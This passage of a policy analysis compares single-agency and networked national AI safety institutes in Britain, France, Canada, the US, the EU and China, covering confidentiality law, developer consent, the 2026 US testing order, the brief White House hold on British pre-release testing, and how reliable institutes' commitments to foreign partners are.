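In Britain, the testers work for UK AISI, so one organisation holds the whole result. Its directors would probably need ministers' approval to release it. Computer Weekly reported that a minister told the House of Lords the institute would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which should shorten the route to a decision. Staff must respect any confidentiality agreement with the developer. The Official Secrets Act 1989 also makes it a crime for officials to disclose certain kinds of information if doing so damages security, defence or international relations.

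In France, several of INESIA's members might each hold part of the result. Inria researchers could discover the ability, the metrology laboratory LNE could check the measurements, and the cybersecurity agency ANSSI could work out which hospitals were exposed. These bodies also do their own AI work. Inria launched a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating AI in 2026, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA* describes a day when INESIA presented its work on how AI affects the security of critical information systems.

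Several French secrecy rules could apply at once. Public servants are bound by professional secrecy, and the law on business secrets protects the developer. A 1968 law, one of the "blocking statutes" that securities regulators had to find ways around, forbids people in France to give foreign authorities technical information that would harm the country's sovereignty, security or essential economic interests, unless an international agreement provides otherwise. If the state classified the result as a defence secret, only people with a security clearance and a need to know could see it, so an Inria researcher without clearance could lose access to a finding she had helped make.

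A foreign partner would also have to find out who could release the complete result. The two government departments that steer INESIA might have to decide. One of them, the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, also oversees the protection of defence secrets.

However, a network can pass on some warnings faster through a member agency. ANSSI already deals with foreign cybersecurity agencies and could warn them about the weakness in the hospital software without revealing anything about the model. Hospitals abroad might get the warning quickly, but the foreign AI safety institute could hear about it late or not at all. Britain could also send warnings this way, because its National Cyber Security Centre has its own foreign partners.

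The single agency therefore has the clearest advantage when a result is confidential but not classified. Once a security service classifies a result, neither institute can release it alone. Results about the most dangerous abilities may often be classified because, as the think tank CEPA points out, institutes can test models with national-security information that developers lack. A developer's consent would not be enough to release a result that drew on such information.

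In Canada, the file's legal protection would depend on who held it. If the industry ministry, where the institute is based, held the file, it would fall under the Access to Information Act. The act generally requires federal bodies to refuse public requests for a company's trade secrets and for information that a foreign government gave them in confidence. CIFAR, which runs part of the institute's research, is a charity, so contracts would probably have to protect a file held there. A British official would want to know whether the ministry intended to pass the file on.

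### Legal gateways

Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78*, allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with the "regulatory authorities of third countries". The exchange must be necessary and comply with any relevant international and trade agreements, and the foreign country must have made a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection.

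This gateway may be too narrow for the Network. Most AI safety institutes are not regulators, so it is doubtful whether the EU AI Office could use paragraph 5 to send UK AISI a developer's confidential file. The Office could send published findings and perhaps summaries that revealed nothing confidential. France, as a member state, could also use paragraph 5, but the provision would not clearly cover a result that INESIA obtained outside the work of applying the Act.

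The same article imposes the duty of secrecy that makes a gateway necessary. The European Commission's *Recital 167* says that everyone who applies the Act should protect trade secrets, national security interests and classified information. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises the Act for not distinguishing between publishing information and disclosing it in confidence to an authority. Institutes need that distinction because sharing information with a foreign partner that has strict secrecy rules is much less risky than publishing it on a website.

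The legal position in Britain, France and Canada is harder to establish. Neither the Cabinet Office's announcement nor the Australian Government's overview names a law that would let an institute pass on a developer's confidential information. Such a law may still exist, and an institute may not always need one. Financial regulators need gateways largely because the laws that let them demand records also restrict what they may do with them. UK AISI mostly receives information voluntarily, and British government departments can generally share what they hold unless a law or a duty of confidence prevents it. For information given voluntarily, the limit is whatever the institute promised the developer. Foreign partners can rarely read that promise, whereas securities regulators had to show IOSCO what their laws allowed before joining its memorandum.

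### The developer's consent

In 2026, access to Anthropic's models depended more on the company's decisions than on any gateway. The EU has the AI Act, a single AI Office and a published provision for sharing, but its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to Mythos only when Anthropic agreed. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reports that the company told the Commission of its decision around the end of May. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* reports that ENISA began testing a later version, Mythos 5, after months of talks. The same article reports that UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, at about the time when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from it. The institute had the same staff and worked under the same law in both cases.

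Structure has less effect on how much is shared when developers often refuse consent. Suppose a single agency approves 90% of requests to share a result, and a network of five bodies that must all agree approves 59%, as in the earlier example. If the developer always consents, the gap is 31 percentage points. If the developer consents only a fifth of the time, the single agency shares 18% of results and the network 12%, a gap of six points. In that case, raising the network's approval rate to match the single agency's would increase its sharing by half, but persuading developers always to consent could increase it fivefold.

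The two obstacles can also reinforce each other. A developer that lets an institute test a model may want to know who else will see the results, and it can judge one agency's security more easily than that of four bodies. A networked institute could reduce this disadvantage by naming one member to hold confidential files and by asking the developer to approve a list of foreign recipients before testing starts. Such a list would also help a single agency, which would not have to go back for permission after finding something dangerous.

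## What changed when the United States moved model testing to several agencies?

In June 2026 the United States gave agencies outside its institute a leading role in testing AI models. The companies, the president and most of the laws stayed the same, so this is the nearest thing to a before-and-after test of an institute's structure. Within four months British testers had lost early access to new American models, which is roughly what we would expect if networked institutes are difficult partners.

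Other events in the same months could also have affected British access. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and its hacking ability eight weeks before the change, and the American institute lost two heads in 2026. How each decision was made therefore matters more here than the order of events.

### The arrangement before June

Until June, US CAISI was the industry's main contact for testing. It had carried out more than 40 evaluations, and in May 2026 it reached new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A foreign institute that wanted to discuss an unreleased American model had an obvious counterpart in US CAISI, although it already relied on the Energy Department and others for weapons expertise.

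### What the order assigns to whom

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about cybersecurity, and only its third section deals with testing models. That section gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build a classified process for testing how well models can hack, and to design a voluntary framework for developers.

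| Body | Role in testing models |
|---|---|
| Treasury, NSA and CISA | Build the benchmarks and design the framework together |
| Director of the NSA | Determines when a model counts as a "covered frontier model" |
| National Cyber Director, in the White House | Advises on the design and on the NSA director's determination |
| President's assistant for science and technology | Advises on the design and on the NSA director's determination |
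| NIST, the parent of US CAISI | Advises on the design only |
| US CAISI | None by name |
| Developers | May ask whether a model is covered, offer early access and help to choose "trusted partners" |

The NSA makes the most important decision in the process but doesn't run all of it. The wording is slightly ambiguous, because the director's determination could refer to the general threshold, the status of each model, or both. Treasury helps design the tests, but the director doesn't have to consult it about the result.

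The benchmarks cover only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside them. US CAISI could keep testing for biological risks under its own agreements. The order therefore moved only the cyber testing, although that was the part governments were most worried about after Mythos.

Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", which may happen before public release. If a developer plans to give a model to a few banks and hospitals on 1 September and to everyone on 1 October, the government could have it from 2 August, 60 days before the public does. The order rules out compulsory licensing, so a developer can decline to take part.

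The order does not mention foreign governments. If UK AISI counted as a trusted partner, it would get the model in this example on 1 September, a month before the public release. But the purpose of choosing partners is to "promote secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure, which fits an electricity company better than a foreign testing institute. If UK AISI isn't a trusted partner, the order contains no rule on when a developer may give it a model.

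The White House had considered giving the Commerce Department, the institute's parent, an even smaller role. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft from May left the department out of the consultations. The draft also allowed the government up to 90 days of access, while some industry officials wanted 14.

The NSA has plenty of experts, but the other agencies may have taken on the new work before they had people to do it. The order called for faster recruitment of cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force programme, which had hired only ten people by late May, according to Defense One (2026).

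Under the order, the United States tests cyber capabilities through a network of agencies that keep their own staff and budgets. The decision about whether a model is covered is centralized, because the NSA director can make it without the other agencies' consent. The order gives no one the same power over foreign access, and it makes no agency responsible for telling British officials whether UK AISI can have a model early.

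### The evaluations disappear from public view

Citing several people familiar with the matter, Hsiao (2026) reported on 10 June in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the administration had told US CAISI to stop publishing evaluations of leading models. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and senators raised the issue in a letter. The Associated Press found in November that the institute was still not publishing its research, in a story carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

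The order doesn't require this halt in publishing. It allows agencies to share benchmark results with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and it doesn't cover US CAISI's own reports. The halt seems to have been a separate decision made at about the same time, and one instruction to one institute was enough to carry it out. In a network whose members publish under their own mandates, an administration would have to instruct several institutes. That might not stop a determined White House, but it would create more chances for someone to object.

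The halt was a loss for other governments. Institutes have published most of what they tell each other, so a foreign institute could read American results without asking permission. It now has to ask, and some findings may depend on classified tests that the Americans cannot describe.

The framework for developers is also secret. The White House finished it in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Tucker (2026) had already reported in early August that many details were confidential, in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*.

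The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and got 132 pages. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, obtained them, judged that they revealed the framework only "very partly", and quoted the first page in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

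As a result, foreign institutes can't tell whether the framework has any rule about allies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes ways to strengthen the order, warns against relying on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". Its concern is AI's effect on the American economy and industry, but other governments are in much the same position with American test results, since they have to decide whether to believe the NSA without being able to check its work.

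American agencies still published general advice. In October, the NSA (2026) joined the institute, CISA and others in advising organisations on how to prepare for and manage AI incidents. This suggests that the administration objected more to publishing findings about particular models than to publishing on AI safety in general.

### New names and a new task force

On 29 September Trump signed another order, which replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) presents the change as the start of a new era, but its legal effect is small. *Trump Signs 'Super Intelligence' EO, Industry Accord* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the new term covers the same technologies as the old one until Congress or a president decides otherwise, and that officials had 60 days to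 propose a new definition. The order did not change who tests models, but US CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, its third name in three years.

On the same day, the White House published an accord with the leaders of six technology companies. They promised four layers of checks on their most advanced models: monitoring during training and use, an internal team that confirms the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". By November, the administration had not explained how it would check whether the companies complied. The accord gives private auditors a role in checking models but doesn't settle which government agency tests them, and Edwards' account of it mentions no foreign institute.

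In October, the administration added a coordinating body, the Super Intelligence Force. The force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that the force had asked the president's science advisers to study the risks, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models.

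The new body also divided the work differently. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, is its chair. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, will run a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a system for companies to report breaches, jailbreaks and other incidents.

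CISA, one of the three bodies that led the work under the June order, had no visible part in the task force. Experts told Eric Geller that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*). A foreign institute that had worked out whom to contact in June would have had to do so again in November.

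The American institute had meanwhile become weaker. Its head, who had arrived after Collin Burns's dismissal in April, resigned after a few months, and the director of NIST was its acting head. Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked the institute's staff to report to it informally. Some critics feared this would lead officials to soften the institute's findings to benefit the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the institute more attention and money.

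Testing had therefore spread to more agencies while control over it moved towards the White House. A network does not have to develop this way. Two departments steer France's INESIA, and nothing comparable to the White House's role is visible there. The shift in control matters at least as much as the spread of testing when judging the American case as evidence about structure.

### The hold on British access

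On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had reviewed them. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) attributes the report to a senior administration official and another person familiar with the matter. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

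*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, which makes sense if a new model can find weaknesses in widely used software. But the senior official also gave a reason that had little to do with computer security, "because they're American companies", and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

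Anthropic seems to have complied. It did not give Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI, and it announced that only certain American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the government to widen access. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model for British testing.

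OpenAI's position is less clear, because it declined to comment and UK AISI had tested its GPT-6 Astra before release at about the same time. Either the American review of that model had already ended or the policy was less uniform than the official suggested.

Britain had little to bargain with, since UK AISI cannot compel a company to provide a model. Henry de Zoete, one of its directors, publicly acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had met Trump at the United Nations two days before Politico's report, so Britain could at least raise the issue with him.

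The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give Britain early access. In *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), Reuters interpreted this as a softer stance on international AI safety work. The White House and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions. The British government was preparing to push for tougher security measures and international regulation, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

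The hold lasted longer than the 17 days between the two newspaper reports, because Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 when the first report appeared. It is unclear how soon after the reversal UK AISI received another model from Anthropic, or whether it ever tested Mythos 5.1.

### Did the number of agencies cause the hold?

There is good reason to suspect that it did. Before June, the American body that developers dealt with most was also UK AISI's partner, and the two had tested unreleased models together. Officials who had worked with the British might have argued for an exception, or known how to protect a model while both teams examined it. The Office of the National Cyber Director was not part of that relationship.

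Several agencies can also take longer over a review. In an invented example, three agencies each need ten days with a new model. If they work one after another, they use all 30 days that the order allows, and a British team waiting for them loses 20 more days than if they worked at the same time. One agency with all the necessary experts might also finish in ten days. The delay in this example comes more from poor coordination than from the number of agencies.

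The evidence for national-security priorities and White House control is stronger. The Office of the National Cyber Director made its request directly to the companies. No testing agency had to approve British access, so having several agencies did not create more chances for a veto. The White House could have made the same request for the same reason if US CAISI had still been doing all the tests.

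The hold also fits a wider pattern of American control over who could use new models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by July the administration was already choosing which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Bloomberg reported that earlier in the year it had stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Neither restriction was specific to UK AISI or to joint testing. A government that limits access for American companies and foreign customers would probably limit it for a foreign institute too, however it organised its own testers.

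The reversal also suggests that having several agencies did not cause the hold, because the hold ended without a fall in the number of agencies. Someone in the White House apparently changed their mind. However, the new task force was starting work at the time and had told developers on 9 October to report security incidents, so the public evidence doesn't rule out that better coordination helped to end the hold.

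The United States had also become a less dependable partner before it spread testing across several agencies. US CAISI missed the Network's joint exercise on AI agents in July 2025, when one agency was still in charge of testing.

Britain's experience also suggests that having a single agency does not protect a country from losing access to models. UK AISI was the best-funded institute in the world, had a single management and had tested American models for two years, but it still lost access. Where the companies were based mattered more than how either institute was structured. If Anthropic had been British, the Office of the National Cyber Director would have had much less influence over it.

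The national-security explanation is therefore more likely. The loss of US CAISI's central role may still have contributed, because it left nobody with both a say in the decision and a reason to speak up for the British.

### The American case and the predictions

The earlier predictions compared single agencies with networks under similar laws, budgets and politics. The American change is a rough test of some of these predictions, although politics also changed.

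| Prediction for a network | What happened after June 2026 | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Is slower to arrange tests of unreleased models, or fails | Britain lost early access until about October | Yes, but one White House office made the decision |
| Has wider expertise | The NSA's skills in classified cyber work became central | Probably, but the results are secret |
| Shares published material about as readily | US CAISI stopped publishing evaluations, while joint advice to organisations continued | No, which suggests politics |
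| Shares confidential results more slowly | No public record of requests and replies | Unknown |
| Keeps a standing arrangement, if its members must agree to end it | The White House suspended British access and later restored it | Not a test, because no agency appears to have had a veto |
| Continues when it loses a body | The framework went ahead while the institute lost its head | Partly |

The first row is weak evidence for the theory, although it appears to support it best. The theory predicted that an agreement would fail because some member withheld consent. An agreement did fail, but there is no sign that the NSA, Treasury or CISA withheld consent, so the cause was probably something else.

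The publication halt is more informative because the theory predicted that adding agencies would not affect publication. Only the institute that wrote a finished evaluation is needed to publish it. An order from above explains the halt better than the change in structure does. That explanation also weakens the case for blaming the hold on structure, since both decisions came from an administration that was tightening control over information about powerful models.

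The American case also provides little evidence about the value of vetoes. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA all answer to the president, as US CAISI did through the Commerce Department. Tsebelis would therefore still count a single veto player on any question the White House cared about, even though the number of agencies rose after June.

Two of the four bank regulators in the Basel II dispute, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve, had legal independence from the White House, so each could hold up a rule for years. This made the United States slow, but it also meant that no single office could have stopped or restarted the work within a few weeks. The agencies that now test AI models have no such independence. Foreign partners therefore got the inconvenience of a network, with several bodies to contact and a changing division of work, without the stability that many vetoes can provide.

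The public record is also biased towards dramatic events. Newspapers reported the hold because it involved the White House, two famous companies and a close ally. Nobody has reported how long American officials now take to answer an ordinary question from the Canadian or Japanese institute, or whether they still send the same experts to technical meetings. Having several agencies would be most likely to affect these routine contacts, because they rarely reach the White House.

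## Can other governments rely on an institute's commitments?

British testers went without some new American models for several weeks in 2026 because their access depended on the companies' consent. Many of the institutes' promises to each other have a similar weakness. How reliable a promise is depends on what would make an institute, government or company keep it when doing so is against its interests.

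Institutes make three kinds of promise to foreign partners: to take part in joint work, to keep a partner's information confidential, and, sometimes only by implication, to make domestic companies do things such as hand over a model or report an incident.

An institute's commitments can rest on a statute, a multi-year budget, a minister's word or a company's consent. A legislature has to vote to repeal a statute, and a finance ministry usually waits for the next spending round to cut a budget. A minister can change course in a day, and a company can stop cooperating without any formal process.

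The table shows what mainly stood behind each promise in late 2026.

| Institute | Joint work | Confidentiality | Action by companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Own staff and multi-year funding | Secrecy law and agreements with developers | Companies' consent, with a bill in Parliament |
| US CAISI | Annual budget and White House policy | Federal law and agreements with developers | Companies' consent |
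| EU AI Office | Commission staff and budget | AI Act | AI Act, with fines |
| France (INESIA) | Members' staff and a state investment programme | Several secrecy laws | AI Act, which other bodies enforce |
| Canada | Five-year budget from 2024 | Federal law for files the ministry holds | Companies' consent |
| China (CnAISDA) | Members' own resources | Unclear | Voluntary pledges, while the internet regulator holds the compulsory powers |

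### Taking part in joint work

Money and staff matter most for joint tests of public models. UK AISI is best placed, because the government promised it another £120 million only months after disbanding its parent ministry.

The Canadian institute's funding runs out in about 2029, so a partner planning a longer project would be relying on a renewal. But in the clearest lapse so far, the American institute missed the 2025 test of AI agents even though it still had a budget and testers.

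France created INESIA without setting up a new legal body, so a foreign partner relies on four organisations that spend their own money. No public document obliges any of them to put INESIA's foreign commitments ahead of other work. They have delivered so far. France took part in two joint exercises and wrote one of the Network's 2026 papers.

Some commitments survive even if the institute that made them loses interest. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that several national institutes already use Inspect, the British testing software, and that making it an industry standard would take sustained government support. Inspect's code is open, so if Britain stopped maintaining it, its partners could keep working from their own copies. An institute that depends on Britain for early results from unreleased models would have no similar fallback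 if Britain stopped sharing them.

### Keeping information confidential

An institute's promise of confidentiality is more often backed by law than its other promises. An official who leaks a file may face prosecution, regardless of the current minister's view of the foreign partner.

Strict secrecy can limit what an institute can promise its partners. The British government wants to restrict international information sharing under its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes countries, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Of the Network's nine other members, this would include Australia, Canada, the United States, France and the EU but exclude Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore, even though Singapore has co-led all three joint exercises with Britain. The limit presumably covers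 only what regulators collect under the Bill, so it should not stop UK AISI from sending Singapore ordinary test results.

The same Bill would give Britain more information about incidents to share. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), regulated organisations would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours and send a fuller account within 72, with copies to the National Cyber Security Centre. They would also have to report some breaches that had not yet disrupted any service. If an AI agent broke into a British data centre, the operator would have to tell the authorities even if the agent's developer did not want it to. A British promise to warn allies about such incidents would then depend on the victim's legal duty to report, which is much more reliable than the developer's consent.

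CnAISDA's members keep their independence, so a foreign institute would probably want a separate assurance from each member that handled its file. The larger worry is China's 2017 intelligence law, which requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work and would still apply if the members merged into a single agency.

### Making companies act

Partners would probably value this promise most, because the most dangerous findings concern particular companies' models, but it is also the promise most institutes are least able to keep. The EU's institute is best able to keep it, but most leading developers are American or Chinese.

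#### Britain's missing powers

*Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. They include UK AISI's lack of legal power to obtain models, the lack of compulsory incident reporting, and the lack of any power to halt a model's deployment. The committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when official and company safety assessments differ. If UK AISI judged a model dangerous and the developer disagreed, Britain could warn its partners but could not promise them that the release would be delayed.

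Ministers have used diplomacy to fill the gap. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), described weeks of work with developers and the US government to keep the institute's early access, including at a gathering that the King hosted for AI companies in Scotland. He confirmed that the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published the same day, he promised, "We will legislate wherever necessary." He also urged companies not to release systems they could not control, but he had no power to order this.

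In September, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security. On 19 October, a week after Narayan's statement, the government tabled an AI amendment to the cyber bill.

Telecompaper describes the amendment as a measure to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with the details left to later regulations. In a critical article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) instead reads it as a broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run tests and penalise those that refuse. On Smith's reading, a developer could fall under the Bill as a critical supplier once an energy company or data centre used its model.

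Even on this broad reading, the Bill might not restore the access UK AISI lost in 2026. An unreleased model isn't yet supplying a power station, so the legal power would seem to begin at about the time testers want to have finished. The Bill was also not yet law at the start of December. The Commons had considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and Business Quarter lists its return to the Lords for 7 December.

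Companies can also respond to a legal demand by staying out of the market. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Smith blames regulation for such delays. But Britain had no general AI law, so other causes must explain much of its 7%, and the AI Act seems to account for at most the four-point difference between Britain and the EU. That would be a modest loss in return for enforceable rules, although a smaller market than the EU might lose more.

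#### The EU's powers

The EU AI Office can back its commitments with a statute. Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents to the office.

Under the Act's timetable, the powers to enforce these duties took effect a year later, on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

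It is unclear whether the office has used any of these powers against a developer, and four months is too short to judge. The EU's cybersecurity agency had to negotiate for access to Anthropic's Mythos in the spring, before the enforcement powers began. Those powers might not have helped much anyway, because the developers' duties mostly concern models on the European market, and Anthropic had not released Mythos generally. The EU can therefore promise its partners more than any other institute can about models on sale in Europe, but it cannot promise an early look at unreleased ones.

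A foreign partner cannot make the EU use its powers either. The EU kept its exemption from the Basel bank rules for a decade after its peers gave it a poor grade, and a warning from UK AISI would carry less formal weight than that grade.

France's promises about companies mostly depend on the same Act, since INESIA has no enforcement powers of its own. French authorities could act in some cases, but the AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models, including France's Mistral. Canada has less to rely on because its proposed AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, died in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament.

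#### The Chinese companies' pledges

CnAISDA can announce promises by Chinese companies but had no power to enforce them when Singer and colleagues studied it in 2025. In December 2024, an industry alliance under CAICT, one of CnAISDA's members, published safety commitments by 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. They were similar to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AI companies from several countries signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Those companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks and to hold back models whose risks they could not control. Governments signed a separate statement in Seoul.

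In July 2025 the companies renewed these commitments under CnAISDA's name at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to AI Frontiers, the new version put slightly more weight on international cooperation and preventing frontier risks. A month earlier, Singer and colleagues had suggested that concrete commitments at the conference would be an early sign of CnAISDA's domestic influence. The companies did make commitments, but several important ones were missing, most notably DeepSeek, whose R1 model had shaken financial markets that January.

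DeepSeek may have changed its mind, or it may have thought its 2024 signature was enough. Foreign governments cannot easily find out, partly because CAICT's alliance collected the first set of signatures and CnAISDA presented the second. If a single agency kept one list, they could at least ask it why a name had disappeared.

AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. The finding covers only the Seoul commitments, because the companies had only just renewed their Chinese pledges. It is unclear how far they have kept those pledges since. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework from the same month does not show that CnAISDA can influence commercial developers, because the laboratory is state-backed and a member of CnAISDA.

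The Chinese state could force Chinese AI developers to act by using its internet regulator, which already has compulsory testing powers. A partner that needs an enforceable promise about a Chinese model would therefore need the regulator's agreement or an instruction from a higher authority, and CnAISDA can provide neither.

#### Has the new organisation in Shanghai replaced CnAISDA?

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has firmer official backing than CnAISDA, which Geopolitechs had expected it to replace. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed WAICO's founding agreement for China, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). His signature commits the Chinese government, which CnAISDA's website cannot do.

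So far WAICO seems to serve a different purpose. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) lists WAICO's aims as making AI beneficial, safe and fair for all humanity, and quotes President Xi Jinping on answering the call of the Global South. These aims do not include testing models. None of the founding members that Xinhua and China Economic Review name belongs to the Network, so WAICO offers its members' institutes no obvious channel. CnAISDA also continued to present itself as China's representative after the signing.

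The most dependable promise at the launch was Xi's pledge, reported by China Economic Review, of 5,000 training places over five years, mainly for developing countries. The pledge has a number and a deadline, and China can fund the places without help from AI companies. WAICO's aims, by contrast, are too general for anyone to show that a member has violated them.

### The Paris Call

A more recent promise by governments closer to the Network has the same problem. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, refers to "the urgency of achieving tangible and immediate results" in areas such as incident reporting and verification. Its signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared standards and tools. The Prime Minister of Canada published the text as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), so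 it has the backing of a head of government as well as officials.

The Paris Call sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk. It provides for outside testing "where appropriate", wording similar to what the institutes used in 2024 for sharing results. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it and promised shutdown mechanisms, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticized the Call as too weak.

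President Emmanuel Macron's own priorities went further. He wanted independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents and accountability for developers, as Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026) reports. Institutes could carry out the assessments with the companies' consent, and governments could arrange much of the alerting among themselves. Holding developers accountable requires a law, and the signatories without one did not promise to pass one.

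A deadline would have made the Call easier to check. IOSCO gave securities regulators five years to join its memorandum and threatened to take away the votes of any that didn't. The Paris signatories could set a deadline without a treaty, but they would still need a penalty that mattered. The House of Commons committee has started to consider a firmer option and is collecting evidence on Britain's role in securing a global convention on AI safety during the country's G20 presidency in 2027.

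### Are a network's promises weaker?

The clearest public failures don't show that networks break joint promises more often than single agencies, though we might expect this because network members can act independently. A single agency missed the 2025 exercise, and one White House office was behind the hold on British testing. DeepSeek was missing from the 2025 commitments, but it is a company, not a member of CnAISDA, and Anthropic withheld a model from Britain's single agency just as freely.

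No foreign institute has publicly complained that a member of INESIA or the Canadian institute refused to deliver agreed work. This is weak evidence that the networks are reliable, because partners have mostly asked them for translation, analysis and tests of public models, which members can do without each other's consent. Requests for confidential results would test their reliability better, but refusals of those requests would also be the least likely to become public.

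CnAISDA shows that a network can make a promise harder to interpret. Its members issue their own commitments, frameworks and test results, so a partner has to work out which ones the coalition endorses. A similar problem could arise in France if ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency, promised something that Inria would have to carry out. INESIA could reduce the problem by publishing a list of the commitments that bind all four members.

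### Do they last longer?

In the theory of vetoes, a promise is safer when several bodies must agree to end it, and the case that networks make durable commitments starts from this idea. Existing networks don't seem to meet the condition, since no public rule requires all four INESIA members, or all eight members of China's network, to agree before one of them stops cooperating. Governments created these networks by announcement and could probably end them the same way.

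None of the networks in France, Canada, India and China appears to have closed, and neither does any of the five single-agency institutes. The four networks have existed for a combined total of about seven and a half years. If each had a one in three chance of closing every year, there would be about a 5% chance that all four had survived this long (0.67^7.5). The five single-agency institutes have a combined total of about 13 years, so by the same calculation their yearly closure rate could be nearly one in five. The two groups could easily have different closure rates that these records are too short to show.

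An institute's survival is also a poor guide to whether its commitments will last. The American institute survived 2025 but became a less dependable partner. UK AISI began under Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, and now works for Andy Burnham's Labour government with more money than before. Both are single agencies, so centralization can't explain the difference, which probably comes from how far the main parties in each country agree about AI safety.

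A networked institute's skills may survive its abolition better than its commitments do. If a French government abolished INESIA, LNE would still have its laboratories and experience testing AI systems, and a foreign institute could sign a new agreement with it directly. If Britain abolished UK AISI, its testers would probably leave for companies that pay more. An agreement about confidential files would be harder to replace, because the developer might have trusted only the abolished institute.

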